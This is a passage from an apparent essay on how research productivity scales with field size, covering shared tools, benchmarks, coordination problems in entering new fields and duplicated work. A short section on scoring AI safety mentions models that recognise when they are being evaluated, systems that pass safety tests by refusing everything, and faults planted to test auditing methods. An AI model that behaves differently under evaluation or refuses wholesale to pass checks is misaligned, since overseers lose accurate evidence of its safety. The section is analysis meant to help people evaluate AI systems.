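| Total | 15 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Increasing returns are the most common finding, but only because of the studies of whole universities. The studies of teams, which are closest in size to a new field, are evenly split. The tally weights all studies equally because their methods varied too much for the reviewers to compare their quality. Some studies counted research grants, which are an input, as output.

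The disagreements don't all come from poor methods. One study in the review found diminishing returns when it counted publications and increasing returns when it counted citations. Another found increasing returns at 36 of 52 American universities and diminishing returns at the other 16.

In this literature, "economies of scale" usually means that the average cost of a result falls as output grows, which is a claim about average returns. Average returns peak later than marginal returns on an S-curve, so a university with economies of scale might already be past the point where an extra researcher adds the most.

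*Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (Schubert, 2014) gives better evidence of increasing returns at the level of groups. Schubert used survey data on German research groups in three fields and a method that doesn't assume a particular shape of curve. Returns were increasing over some ranges of size and at least constant over the rest, so some groups would have benefited from growing. This is consistent with the lower part of an S-curve, but increasing returns over some range don't imply a minimum size.

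AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* (2016) found two studies of countries, and both point to increasing returns. One found them in more than two thirds of the countries it covered. The other, on economics research, found them everywhere except the United States. The two studies of universities that considered research without teaching found constant returns in Britain and mixed results in the Netherlands.

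AI Impacts called these results preliminary. Most of the eight studies in its review used a technique that compares each university or country with the most efficient ones in the same sample. The technique always rates at least one of them as fully efficient, and errors in the data can easily distort its results. Countries also differ in ways other than the size of their research effort. A small country may get less from its economists because they are further from the leading departments, and hiring more economists wouldn't necessarily change that.

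### Would these studies detect a threshold?

None of this research found a size below which work produces nothing, but most of it would have missed such a threshold. Dong and colleagues fitted power laws, which have no flat beginning, whatever the data look like. Their subfields also all had an official classification code, so someone had already recognised them as areas of research. A group that spent five years on an idea and gave up would appear in the data only if it had published, and then probably as part of some other subfield.

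The evidence on groups comes from established disciplines. Two statisticians at a small university can do respectable work because other people long ago wrote the textbooks, developed the standard software and founded the journals. Their score shows that a small group can be productive in a mature field, but it is very weak evidence about how two people would do if they tried to start a new one.

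A co-authorship network can't fill this gap. If the five researchers who lacked a vocabulary and an instrument had written all their papers together, their field's network would have been completely connected from the first paper, years before they answered any of their questions.

To find a threshold, researchers would have to follow new fields from the start, including those that fail, and record the work done before anyone publishes. They would also need a measure of results other than the number of papers. Until such a study exists, a donor has no good reason to apply a figure such as 6.2 people or 171 authors to a new field. If increasing returns exist there, a donor could better estimate where they begin by asking what the field has to build before it can answer its questions, and how much work that will take.

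## How shared concepts, tools and benchmarks raise later productivity

A good tool can make any amount of effort yield more without changing the shape of the returns curve. Suppose a field's results equal the square root of its effort, and somebody gives it microscopes that triple its results. Returns are then higher at every level of effort but diminish just as they did before. A tool can also make returns increase over some range of effort, which is more likely when the field has to build the tool itself.

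### A cost paid once and reused

Suppose the field has to develop the microscopes itself, which takes 100 researcher-years. Results without them are still √*x*, and results with them are 3√(*x* − 100).

| Total researcher-years | Results without the tool | Results with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 112.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 30.0 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 52.0 |

The tool is worth building in a field that will get 200 researcher-years in total, but not in one that will only ever get 80. If every field chooses correctly, the marginal return jumps about ninefold at 112.5 researcher-years, then diminishes again. This jump is between fields of different sizes, because a single field that has already spent 112 researcher-years without the tool would still need another 100 to build it.

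Biologists have a similar problem with the living cells they experiment on. In the 1970s, Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa, an aggressive line of human cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other cell lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Any laboratory can check its own cells, but it bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

Biological resource centres check, store and distribute cells and microorganisms for everyone. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, measured what difference this makes. Important materials are more likely to end up in a centre, so to isolate the centre's effect they used materials that had moved from smaller collections into the largest one, the American Type Culture Collection, for reasons unrelated to how much people were using them. According to MIT News' *How research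 goes viral*, they compared 108 articles describing these materials with 108 similar articles whose materials hadn't become easier to get.

After the move, citations to the first group were 57% to 135% higher than Furman and Stern would otherwise have expected, depending on the statistical model. The gain was about 40% in the first years and over 125% by the tenth year. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%. Citations rose by 70% for articles in leading journals and by 116% for those in lesser-known journals, perhaps because readers had less reason to trust the latter before the move.

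The design is good, and the articles showed no clear upward trend before the move. Related articles by the same authors also gained citations, so researchers don't seem to have just switched their citations from one paper to another. But some people may have used the materials without citing anything until the centre's catalogue listed what to cite. Such omissions are common with biobanks, which store human samples and medical data. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* (2025) found that, on average, 41.1% of articles linked to a biobank cited none of its reference papers.

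Furman and Stern also roughly estimated the cost of each extra citation. Adding a material to a centre cost at most $10,000. With a 68% boost, an article that would have received 14.3 citations in five years gets another 9.7, at about $1,030 each, compared with at least $2,887 per citation from funding new research. The articles in their study were cited much more often, so each extra citation cost about $240.

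By the same arithmetic, a deposit is better value than new research only if the article would otherwise get at least five citations in five years. In a field of a dozen people, many articles won't get that many. A deposit costs the same however often the article is cited, so its value depends on how many people will use the material later.

Shared resources need continued funding after they are created. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* describes how hard it is to sustain collections of living organisms over the long term. If a collection closes, later researchers may have to pay the original cost of building it again.

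### When access gets cheaper

A tool that already exists can still be too expensive for most researchers to try. In the 1990s, DuPont controlled patents on methods of engineering Cre-lox mice, which let scientists switch genes on in particular types of cell, and Onco mice, which carry genes that make them prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had to get costly licences and report to DuPont every year. After DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

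Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to 130 articles that introduced mice of these two types and 2,041 that introduced other types. The table shows how citations to the first group changed after the agreements, relative to the second.

| Type of follow-on research | Change |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| All citations, first three years measured | +22% |
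| All citations, later years | +43% |
| Senior authors who had not cited that mouse before | +38% |
| Senior authors who had | +13% (not statistically significant) |
| Keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already in use | No significant change |

Most of the growth came from newcomers, and much of it was in new directions. This makes sense if each laboratory previously had to pay its own fixed cost before testing a speculative idea. Murray and colleagues also worried that weaker patent rights might discourage people from making new mice, but the version they published in 2016 found no decline in the creation of new mice.

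The gain could have been larger in later years because newcomers' results gave other people ideas, or because laboratories needed time to get the mice and finish their experiments. If some of these laboratories would otherwise have worked on other mice, the net gain to science was smaller than the gain in citations.

Both studies show that spending on access and reliability can make other people's research more productive, even after the original discovery. Neither study measured results against a field's total effort, so neither shows increasing returns.

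### Words, skills and combinations

A shared vocabulary is also reusable. When two strangers mean the same thing by a term, one can use the other's result without asking what the term means. The number of pairs who might use each other's work grows faster than the number of people, as in Kenna and Berche's model of research groups, so returns can increase until there is more to read than anyone has time for. After that, a good vocabulary still raises the field's output, but each newcomer no longer adds more than the one before.

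Agreed ways of recording work have a similar effect. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows could be reproduced. If a new project depends on three earlier pieces of work, each with an independent 31% chance of being usable, the chance that all three are usable is only 3%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be 73%, so making each piece about three times as reliable would make the project about 24 times as likely to have what it needs.

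Complementary skills produce a sharper threshold. Suppose every result takes a year's work from a theorist, an instrument builder and a statistician. The first two specialists produce no results alone, but adding the third allows one result a year. Six theorists would still produce none. Each further complete team adds another result a year, so returns per team are constant. If one person can do all three jobs, only more slowly, there is no threshold, and specialisation gives a gentler rise like the one in the clothes shop. A field may also be able to recruit people with a missing skill from elsewhere, as the phage group did with physicists.

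In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. An eleventh idea can be paired with 10 existing ideas, and a 101st with 100. If a fixed share of pairs were useful and testing them were free, each new idea would be worth more than the last.

But testing takes work. A field that can test 200 pairs of ideas a year will get through the 45 pairs from ten ideas in less than three months, so another idea is very useful. With a hundred ideas, testing every pair would take about 25 years, and one more idea is worth little unless it is better than those already waiting. Weitzman likewise concluded that the limit on growth may eventually be people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones. In his model, recombination is more likely to bring increasing returns when ideas are scarce.

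A discovery may also become useful only many years later, when someone combines it with another. In the late 1960s, scientists found a heat-loving bacterium, *Thermus aquaticus*, in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park and deposited it in the American Type Culture Collection, although nobody saw a practical use for it. A donor judging the deposit after ten years would have called it a failure, but after more than 15 years the bacterium helped Kary Mullis develop the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize.

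### A common measure

Researchers also need to know which methods work best. If ten teams each test a method on their own data, someone has to make 45 comparisons to test every pair under the same conditions. With a shared test, each team runs its method once. For a hundred methods, 100 runs replace 4,950 comparisons. A shared test therefore keeps the work of comparing methods from growing much faster than the field. This delays diminishing returns, but it doesn't by itself make each new researcher add more than the last.

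ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, provided such a test for object recognition. Its yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, gave every team about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and scored their entries on the same test images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Because the teams had used the same images and scoring, the gap was hard to dismiss, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

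Protein researchers had a shared archive of structures long before they had a good method for predicting them. The Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven structures, collects the three-dimensional shapes that scientists have worked out by experiment. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried about every two years to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, before the experimental answers are public. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on about 170,000 known structures from the archive, predicted most of the contest's proteins with close to experimental accuracy.

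Experimenters had produced those structures over five decades, mostly to learn about particular proteins. DeepMind didn't have to pay this fixed cost, much as radio astronomers hadn't had to pay for wartime radar research. The archive and the contest made AlphaFold possible, but they weren't enough to produce it, since they had existed together for 26 years by then and progress had mostly been gradual.

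In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) argued that machine learning advances quickly because it combines shared data, shared code and contests. Researchers can rerun someone else's experiment within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves. He thought that leaving out any of the three blocks this process.

| What researchers share | What is missing | What they can't do | Donoho's example |
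|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | A contest | Agree on a task and a score | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data and a contest | Code | Build on the winner's method | The Netflix Prize |
| Code and a contest | Data | Work from the same dataset | Clinical research with private records |

If Donoho is right, each of the three parts makes the others more valuable, and the last one a field adds may be worth more than the first. But he was giving an informed opinion, not reporting a controlled comparison like the mouse study. By his own account, the world's computing capacity had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones spread, which could explain much of the progress he described. The companies training the largest language models mostly didn't share them, though he pointed out that they had started from technology open to everyone. This suggests sharing may matter most while a field is being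 established.

Even in Donoho's best example, fast progress came with diminishing returns to some inputs. He noted that scores on classification tasks rose very slowly with model and dataset size, at best as a small power of size and sometimes only as a logarithm. Scores could still rise quickly over time because more people were using more computing power every year.

### What benchmarks cost

A benchmark, a standard test that gives each system a score, makes one kind of progress easier to see and reward. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that machine learning researchers working on a given task had increasingly concentrated on a few datasets. Across the field, datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Some concentration is necessary, because researchers can't compare results without a common test.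 But if a popular set of photographs leaves out most of the world, the many papers that rely on it can have the same gap.

The most convenient tool can also spread faster than the evidence for it. Donoho watched this happen with Seurat, a software package for studying gene activity in single cells. A biologist he worked with went from asking whether to trust it to insisting, a few meetings later, that nobody would take their paper seriously without it. Donoho looked at several competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to use. (Researchers crowd onto topics for other reasons as well.)

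Benchmark scoring also encourages a particular style of research. Donoho described early contests as radically simple but narrow, because they replaced the open-ended task of understanding a dataset with a single number. He also noted that younger data scientists had little patience for thought experiments. Researchers in a young field may need thought experiments to work out what to score. If the five researchers who lacked a vocabulary had adopted a benchmark in their first year, they might have spent the next four improving their scores on a benchmark that measured the wrong thing.

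Some of the apparent progress is luck. Donoho warned that a set of random adjustments can win a close contest. Suppose 25 systems, each with a true accuracy of 90%, are tested on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the winner will on average score about 2.6 points above its true accuracy. One-point improvements reported every few months could therefore be noise.

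Benchmarks also become less useful over time. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions introduced in 2023, rose by 48.9 percentage points in about a year. Once the best systems all score near the maximum, researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart. The test may stop being useful even sooner if its questions leak into training data, because a high score may then reflect memorized answers.

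Errors in a test can matter more as scores rise. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, contained errors. More than half of the virology questions they checked had errors. Such errors hardly affect a comparison between systems scoring 40% and 60%, but when two systems both score above 90%, the higher score may partly reflect agreement with wrong answers.

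A $1 million benchmark that lasts ten years costs $100,000 a year. If systems outgrow it in two years, it costs $500,000 a year, and the fixed cost becomes a regular expense. Each time a field changes the test, it also loses some ability to compare new results with old ones, unless somebody reruns the older systems.

### Why safety is harder to score

Object recognition is unusually well suited to benchmarking. People mostly agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, and the label stays correct as the software improves. A researcher can collect thousands of ordinary examples cheaply, and an error during testing harms nobody.

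Safety properties have few of these advantages. For example, whether a false answer is deceptive depends on its cause as well as its content. A system may give the same wrong answer because it lacks the facts or because training has rewarded it for misleading people. Someone labelling the answers can't tell these cases apart from the text alone, and researchers may not yet agree on a definition that would decide which answers count as deceptive.

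The failures that matter most may also be rare. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those tested. An AI system may also behave differently if it can recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

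A system can also score well on a safety test for the wrong reason. A system that refuses every request will pass a test for harmful answers, and a weak system may pass a test for dangerous behaviour because it lacks the ability to carry it out. If developers train on the test, they may remove the failures it detects and leave similar ones elsewhere. The score then improves faster than safety does, and researchers may mistake the higher score for evidence that their methods are working.

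Researchers can plant a fault in a system and ask other teams to find it. Because the right answer is known, they can compare methods, and teams can reuse the faulty system, just as they can share software for studying the inside of neural networks. But training may produce faults that nobody thought to plant. A method could find every planted fault and still miss those, so researchers would also need evidence from faults that arose naturally.

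## Why researchers may fail to enter a promising field together

Shared tools and complementary skills make researchers more productive when others are working in the same field. The first researchers to enter a field lack these benefits, so it can stay empty for years even if everyone who might join would be better off if they all did.

### An entry game

Suppose each of 100 researchers gets a benefit of 1 from staying in their current field, counting salary, reputation and anything else they care about. Each member of a new field gets a benefit of *n*/40, where *n* is the number of members.

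| Members | Each member earns | Newest member adds to everyone's earnings in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 4.98 |

If the field is empty, the first person to join would give up 1 and get 0.03, so nobody joins. If all 100 have joined, each gets 2.5, and anyone who left would get only 1. Both outcomes are stable, which economists call multiple equilibria. The tipping point is 40 members, where joining and staying out give the same return. If one member leaves, the return to the others falls below 1 and they start to leave too, whereas if one more joins, everyone still outside does better by joining.

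From the 21st member on, each newcomer adds more to the researchers' combined earnings than the 1 they give up by joining. But most of the gain goes to the other members, so a newcomer doesn't gain by joining until the field has 40 members. All 100 researchers may therefore stay where they are, even if they all know this.

The two-player version of this problem is the stag hunt. As ESSEC Knowledge's *Are researchers afraid of novel ideas?* explains, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate will hunt hare instead.

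Development economists use a similar argument for a "big push" in poor countries. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in 1943 that a single new shoe factory might fail because its workers wouldn't spend all their wages on shoes. If many industries started at once, their workers could buy one another's products.

The game doesn't determine which outcome will happen. Frankel (2024) compared seven theories of how people choose in games that need a critical mass. In all of them, players act as if they held a particular belief about how many others will take part. For example, a researcher who thinks the number of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99 expects a return of 1.26 in the new field, and so joins. If the return were *n*/60 instead, the same researcher would expect 0.84 and not join, although everyone would get 1.67 if all 100 joined.

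### When people have different thresholds

Everyone in the entry game has the same tipping point. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter considered a crowd of 100 people whose tipping points differ. One person will riot even if nobody else does, a second will riot if one other person does, a third if two others do, and so on up to the hundredth, who needs 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

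If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the average threshold rises by only 0.01, but the riot ends with the first person because nobody is willing to be second.

If researchers are like this crowd, a survey of their average interest in a new field is a poor guide to whether the field will grow. A funder might also be able to start a field with a grant to one suitable person, as in Granovetter's second crowd, whereas in the entry game it has to get about 40 people to enter.

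Committed people can affect others even when nobody knows who they are. In *Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds*, students on hunger strike watch how many have left. Even a small chance that any given student will stay no matter how many leave changes how the others reason.

### Four models of science

Researchers may also avoid a new idea because they want to agree with their colleagues. Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, assumed that each scientist chooses between two theories on the basis of the evidence, a private judgement and a wish to conform. They treated conformity as unscientific, while accepting that following colleagues can be a sensible way to use what they know. If *m* is the average choice, from −1 (everyone picks the old theory) to 1 (everyone picks the new one), the community settles where

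*m* = tanh(*βh* + *βJm*)

Here *h* is the strength of the evidence for the new theory, *J* is the strength of conformity, and *β* is larger when private judgements are more alike. The tanh function keeps the answer between −1 and 1. If *βJ* is below 1, there is only one solution. If *βJ* is above 1 and the evidence isn't decisive, there are two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them.

The table sets *βJ* to 1.5 and starts with a community that favours the old theory.

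| Evidence for the new theory (*βh*) | Share choosing it if nobody conforms | Share choosing it with conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 18% |
| 0.21 | 60% | 96% |

The last bit of evidence persuades nearly everyone because it removes the outcome in which most scientists keep the old theory. Conformity then helps the better theory, which gets 96% support instead of 60%. Brock and Durlauf also found that a community with more varied opinions is less likely to get stuck on a worse theory.

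There is good evidence that people conform. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) cites a classic experiment in which people went along with an obviously wrong majority about 30% of the time. But choosing a research topic has larger consequences than answering a question in a laboratory. Brock and Durlauf left funding and the ability to publish out of their model. They suspected that adding these wouldn't change their main results, but hadn't proved it.

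Besancenot and Vranceanu (2015), in *Fear of novelty*, modelled the stag hunt more directly. In their model, a new idea becomes a field only if a critical mass of researchers adopts it at the same time. Otherwise, those who adopted it lose their investment. Because each researcher has only an imperfect impression of how good the idea is, the model has a single quality cutoff, and only ideas above it start a field.

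A simplified version of the model shows why good ideas can fall below the cutoff. Suppose existing work is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and the new field succeeds only if at least 40% of researchers join. In such games, when impressions of the idea are nearly accurate, a researcher right at the cutoff usually considers every level of participation equally likely. The field then has a 60% chance of reaching critical mass, so researchers adopt the idea only if its value is at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67. They ignore ideas worth between 1 and 1.67, although they would all gain by adopting one together. If the field needs 80% of researchers, the cutoff rises to 5. When uncertainty is great, Besancenot and Vranceanu found that the cutoff can fall below the value of existing work, so researchers may all adopt a bad idea.

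Expectations matter for a different reason in *Research Cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2007), which models researchers who divide their time between working in existing fields and inventing new ones. A paper's value to its author combines its intrinsic value, which falls as a field fills up, and a citation premium, which depends on how many people write in the field afterwards. Depending on the model's parameters, researchers either invent new fields all the time or alternate between periods of inventing and periods of only working in existing fields.

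A larger citation premium encourages invention, because founders of a field expect later authors to cite them. If the premium is large enough, expectations can be self-fulfilling. People who expect new fields to attract followers invent more of them, and the best of these do attract followers. This can happen even though the intrinsic value of papers in a field diminishes from the start, so a coordination problem doesn't prove that a field has increasing returns in knowledge. The model makes the very strong simplifying assumption that researchers who invent new fields can never return to older ones.

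Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, studied who gets permanent jobs. In their model, each scientist belongs to either a better or a worse school of thought and never switches. Senior scientists train students in their own school, and a randomly chosen senior scientist decides whether each candidate gets tenure. Better candidates tend to do better research, but evaluators also favour their own school.

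Suppose unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60% of candidates from the better school and 50% from the worse one, but bias makes evaluators' error rates a fifth lower for candidates from their own school and a fifth higher for the others. If only 10% of senior scientists belong to the better school, 54% of its candidates get tenure, compared with 58% from the worse school. The better school then shrinks until it disappears. With these numbers, it needs about 22% of senior posts to survive.

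Better tests can reverse the decline. In this example, unbiased evaluators would only need to reject 54% of the worse school's candidates instead of 50%. Akerlof and Michaillat pointed to astronomy, where Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun won few converts for almost a century after he published it in 1543. It spread quickly after Galileo's telescopes showed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus. Good tests don't help if people ignore them when they decide on promotions. Statistics published in 1961 suggested that radical mastectomy saved no more lives than less damaging operations, but it made up 86% of surgical treatments for breast cancer in 1968.

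These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Akerlof and Michaillat chose them as illustrations. The model also assumes the better school already has its first members, so it is better at explaining why a small field may die out than why nobody starts one.

Some explanations for empty fields don't involve coordination. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argued that funders can't easily observe how hard scientists work or how much risk they take, and that this discourages risky projects. Vranceanu and Besancenot (2024), in *Reluctance to pursue breakthrough research*, suggested that able researchers publish more papers to distinguish themselves from weaker colleagues, at the expense of exploratory work. If either explanation is right, getting 40 researchers to move together may not help, because each would still have a reason to choose safer projects.

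### Getting the first forty to move

In the entry game, a funder could promise to top up the earnings of anyone who joins to slightly more than 1. If all 100 researchers believe the promise, they join, each earns 2.5, and the funder pays nothing. The promise costs the most if recruitment stalls at 20 members. The funder then pays about 10 in total, which is what ten researchers earn by not joining.

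Promises of support are harder to believe in practice. A three-year grant won't reassure someone who expects the field to take ten years to fill, so guaranteed permanent posts may work better. It also matters who controls promotion. Akerlof and Michaillat cite a study of fields in which a star scientist had died early. The star's collaborators published much less afterwards, while outsiders, many of them new to the field, published much more and were highly cited. This suggests that established researchers can keep newcomers out, and promising newcomers money wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

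Conferences let potential members see how many others are interested and know that the others have seen it too. In theory, one highly visible event might be enough to get them to enter a field together. Morris and Yildiz (2016), in *Crises*, showed that a large shock felt by everyone can change what most people do before conditions alone would have justified it. There is little evidence from science. The phage group's summer course brought people together, but it also taught them methods, so we can't tell how much of its success came from people meeting one another.

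Researchers could also sign a pledge to join the field if at least 39 others do. In the entry game, nobody can lose by signing. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter do this with money, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. A pledge to change careers is harder to enforce, because nobody can make a scientist change jobs. Whoever writes the pledge also has to guess the tipping point. A pledge that takes effect at 30 members leaves all of them worse off, and one that requires 90 may never take effect.

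The best evidence on getting scientists to change topic concerns money. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) studied calls for proposals in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared who applied with the money on offer and the topic's similarity to each scientist's earlier work. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in grants to change direction by 30%, a change he often saw in the data. At that rate, moving 40 scientists that far would take $160 million.

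Familiarity with a grant's topic affected whether scientists applied much more than the size of the grant did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic raised a scientist's chance of applying by roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. Physicists also tend to avoid unfamiliar topics. Gautheron (2023) followed 2,195 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that the effort of learning a new area shaped how they redirected their work.

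Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four or five years. A funder who wants a permanent field can't rely on a single round of grants.

These figures may be too pessimistic for a new field. They describe established biomedical scientists, who have more specialised training to give up than students do. Some scientists may also have stayed away because they expected few colleagues on the new topic, and a funder that moved many people at once might persuade them to switch for less money. Myers (2020) didn't measure this in *The Elasticity of Science*, but he found that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the grants' extra cost. He knew of no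 grant whose purpose was simply to let a laboratory change its focus.

### Empty for a good reason

A field may also be empty because it is a bad idea. Suppose each researcher's return is *n*/200 instead of *n*/40. Even if all 100 researchers joined, each would get only 0.5, so they are right to stay away. But the first person to join either field would get almost nothing, so the two look the same from outside.

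Past failures are hard to interpret too. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) describe the choice facing Didier Queloz, who began a PhD in 1992 and considered looking for planets around other stars. A decade of searching had found none, which made success less likely but had also discouraged his competitors. He joined the search and helped make a historic discovery. His story shows that an abandoned field can be worth entering, but many students who took the same risk in other fields presumably failed, and few people write about them.

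The easiest way to test for a coordination problem is to ask researchers whether they would join the field if 40 good colleagues did. If they say no because they think the question has no answer, a conference or a pledge won't help. Asking what went wrong in earlier attempts makes their answers more informative. If someone got promising results but couldn't find a job or a collaborator, that is evidence of a coordination problem, whereas if someone had both and still found nothing using methods that should have worked, that is evidence against the field.

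One can also look at people who don't depend on the field for a career, such as tenured professors, retired scientists and amateurs like Grote Reber, the early radio astronomer. If they make progress, the field may be empty only because others can't risk their careers on it. If they have tried and lost interest, the problem is probably the idea itself, unless the work needs a team.

A funder can go further and pay a small team with all the necessary skills, then see whether its members achieve more together than they did separately. In a larger trial, the funder would subsidize the field until it passed its supposed tipping point, then end the subsidy. If 80 people have joined and most leave when the subsidy ends, even though they could find jobs in the field, working in it was probably never worth *n*/40 to them.

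## Crowding, herding and duplicated work in fast-growing fields

After a field passes its tipping point, several people may soon be doing work that one could have done. This duplication bends the returns curve downwards, and it can start while shared tools are still making everyone more productive.

### Twenty approaches

Suppose a field has 20 possible approaches to its main question, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Each researcher has a 95% chance of missing any particular approach, so *n* researchers cover 20 × (1 − 0.95^*n*) approaches on average. Twenty researchers cover about 12.8 approaches, and tripling the field to 60 raises that to only about 19.1.

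Suppose the researchers also share software and methods, so that each approach someone covers yields one result, plus 5% for every researcher in the field.

| Researchers | Approaches covered | Chance that the next researcher covers a new one | Total results | Results added by the next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 60% | 12.0 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 36% | 25.7 | 1.38 |
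| 40 | 17.4 | 13% | 52.3 | 1.26 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 5% | 76.3 | 1.14 |

The tools keep improving as the field grows, so an approach yields twice as much in a field of 60 as in a field of 20. But the marginal return peaks at about 20 researchers, because beyond that growing overlap lowers it by more than better tools raise it. Average results per researcher hardly change between 20 and 60, so they don't show this decline.

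Economists call the overlap "stepping on toes" and usually represent it with an exponent. In models like the one in Jones and Williams (1999), *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, the number of new ideas per year is

new ideas = *δ* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^*φ*

where *R* is current research effort, *A* is the stock of existing knowledge and *δ* is a constant. If *λ* is 1, nobody duplicates anything and twice the effort gives twice the ideas. If *λ* is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 41% more. The marginal return to effort is always *λ* times the average, so with *λ* at 0.5 an extra researcher adds half of what the average one produces.

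The other exponent, *φ*, measures how much past knowledge helps. If both exponents are 0.5, a field with four times the researchers and four times the knowledge produces four times as many ideas. That is the same number per researcher, because duplication cancels the gain from the added knowledge.

Jones and Williams found that a market economy typically invests too little in research, even when some of the work is duplicated, because so much of the benefit goes to other people. The only exceptions in their model combined extremely strong congestion with very high interest rates. Their earlier paper, *Measuring The Social Return To R&D* (1998), estimated that the best level of investment is at least two to four times the actual level. These results are for whole economies, so a particular field could still be overcrowded.

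### How credit divides the work

Researchers want to find things out, and they want credit for it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that wanting credit can be good for science. According to the forum post *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, the argument is that people who care only about the truth all work on the best-supported hypothesis, while people who want recognition have a reason to try a neglected but plausible one, where they would have fewer rivals.

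An invented case has 20 researchers and two lines of research. The first line has a 0.8 × *n*/(*n* + 5) chance of producing a discovery when *n* people work on it. The second has half that chance with the same number of people.

| How researchers choose | On the first line | On the second line | Expected discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising line | 20 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Everyone maximises their own chance of credit | 15 | 5 | 0.80 |
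| A planner assigns them | 13 | 7 | 0.81 |

With 15 people on the popular line and 5 on the other, each researcher has a 4% chance of making the discovery, so nobody gains by switching. This division is very close to the best one, but it puts two people too many on the popular line, because some of the credit a newcomer gains there would otherwise have gone to a colleague. In the terms of the clothes shop example, researchers seeking credit equalize the average returns of the two lines, whereas a planner would equalize the marginal returns.

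The philosopher Michael Strevens has defended the priority rule, which gives credit to the first person to make a discovery, on similar grounds. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he accepted that the rule works this well only under certain conditions, and examined how it might fail. The invented case shows two of these conditions. Researchers have to know roughly how many others are on each line, which is difficult in a field that doubles every year. Returns on both lines also have to diminish from the first researcher onward, or the second line might stay empty, like the new field in the entry game.

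Rubin and Schneider object in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that such models omit important aspects of how scientists give credit. For example, if people tend to cite a famous latecomer instead of an unknown pioneer, the pioneer has less reason to leave a crowded topic.

Competition also affects the quality of research. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this with the Protein Data Bank, which records when each team worked on a protein structure and how well the finished model fits the experimental data. They used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be part of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the structures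 were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether racing lowers the quality of work on important proteins or whether those proteins are just harder to work on. They looked at structural genomics groups, which the US government funds to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams' structures. The link between a protein's importance and low quality was weaker in the structural genomics groups' work, as expected if racing is the cause. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when told that a project was very competitive.

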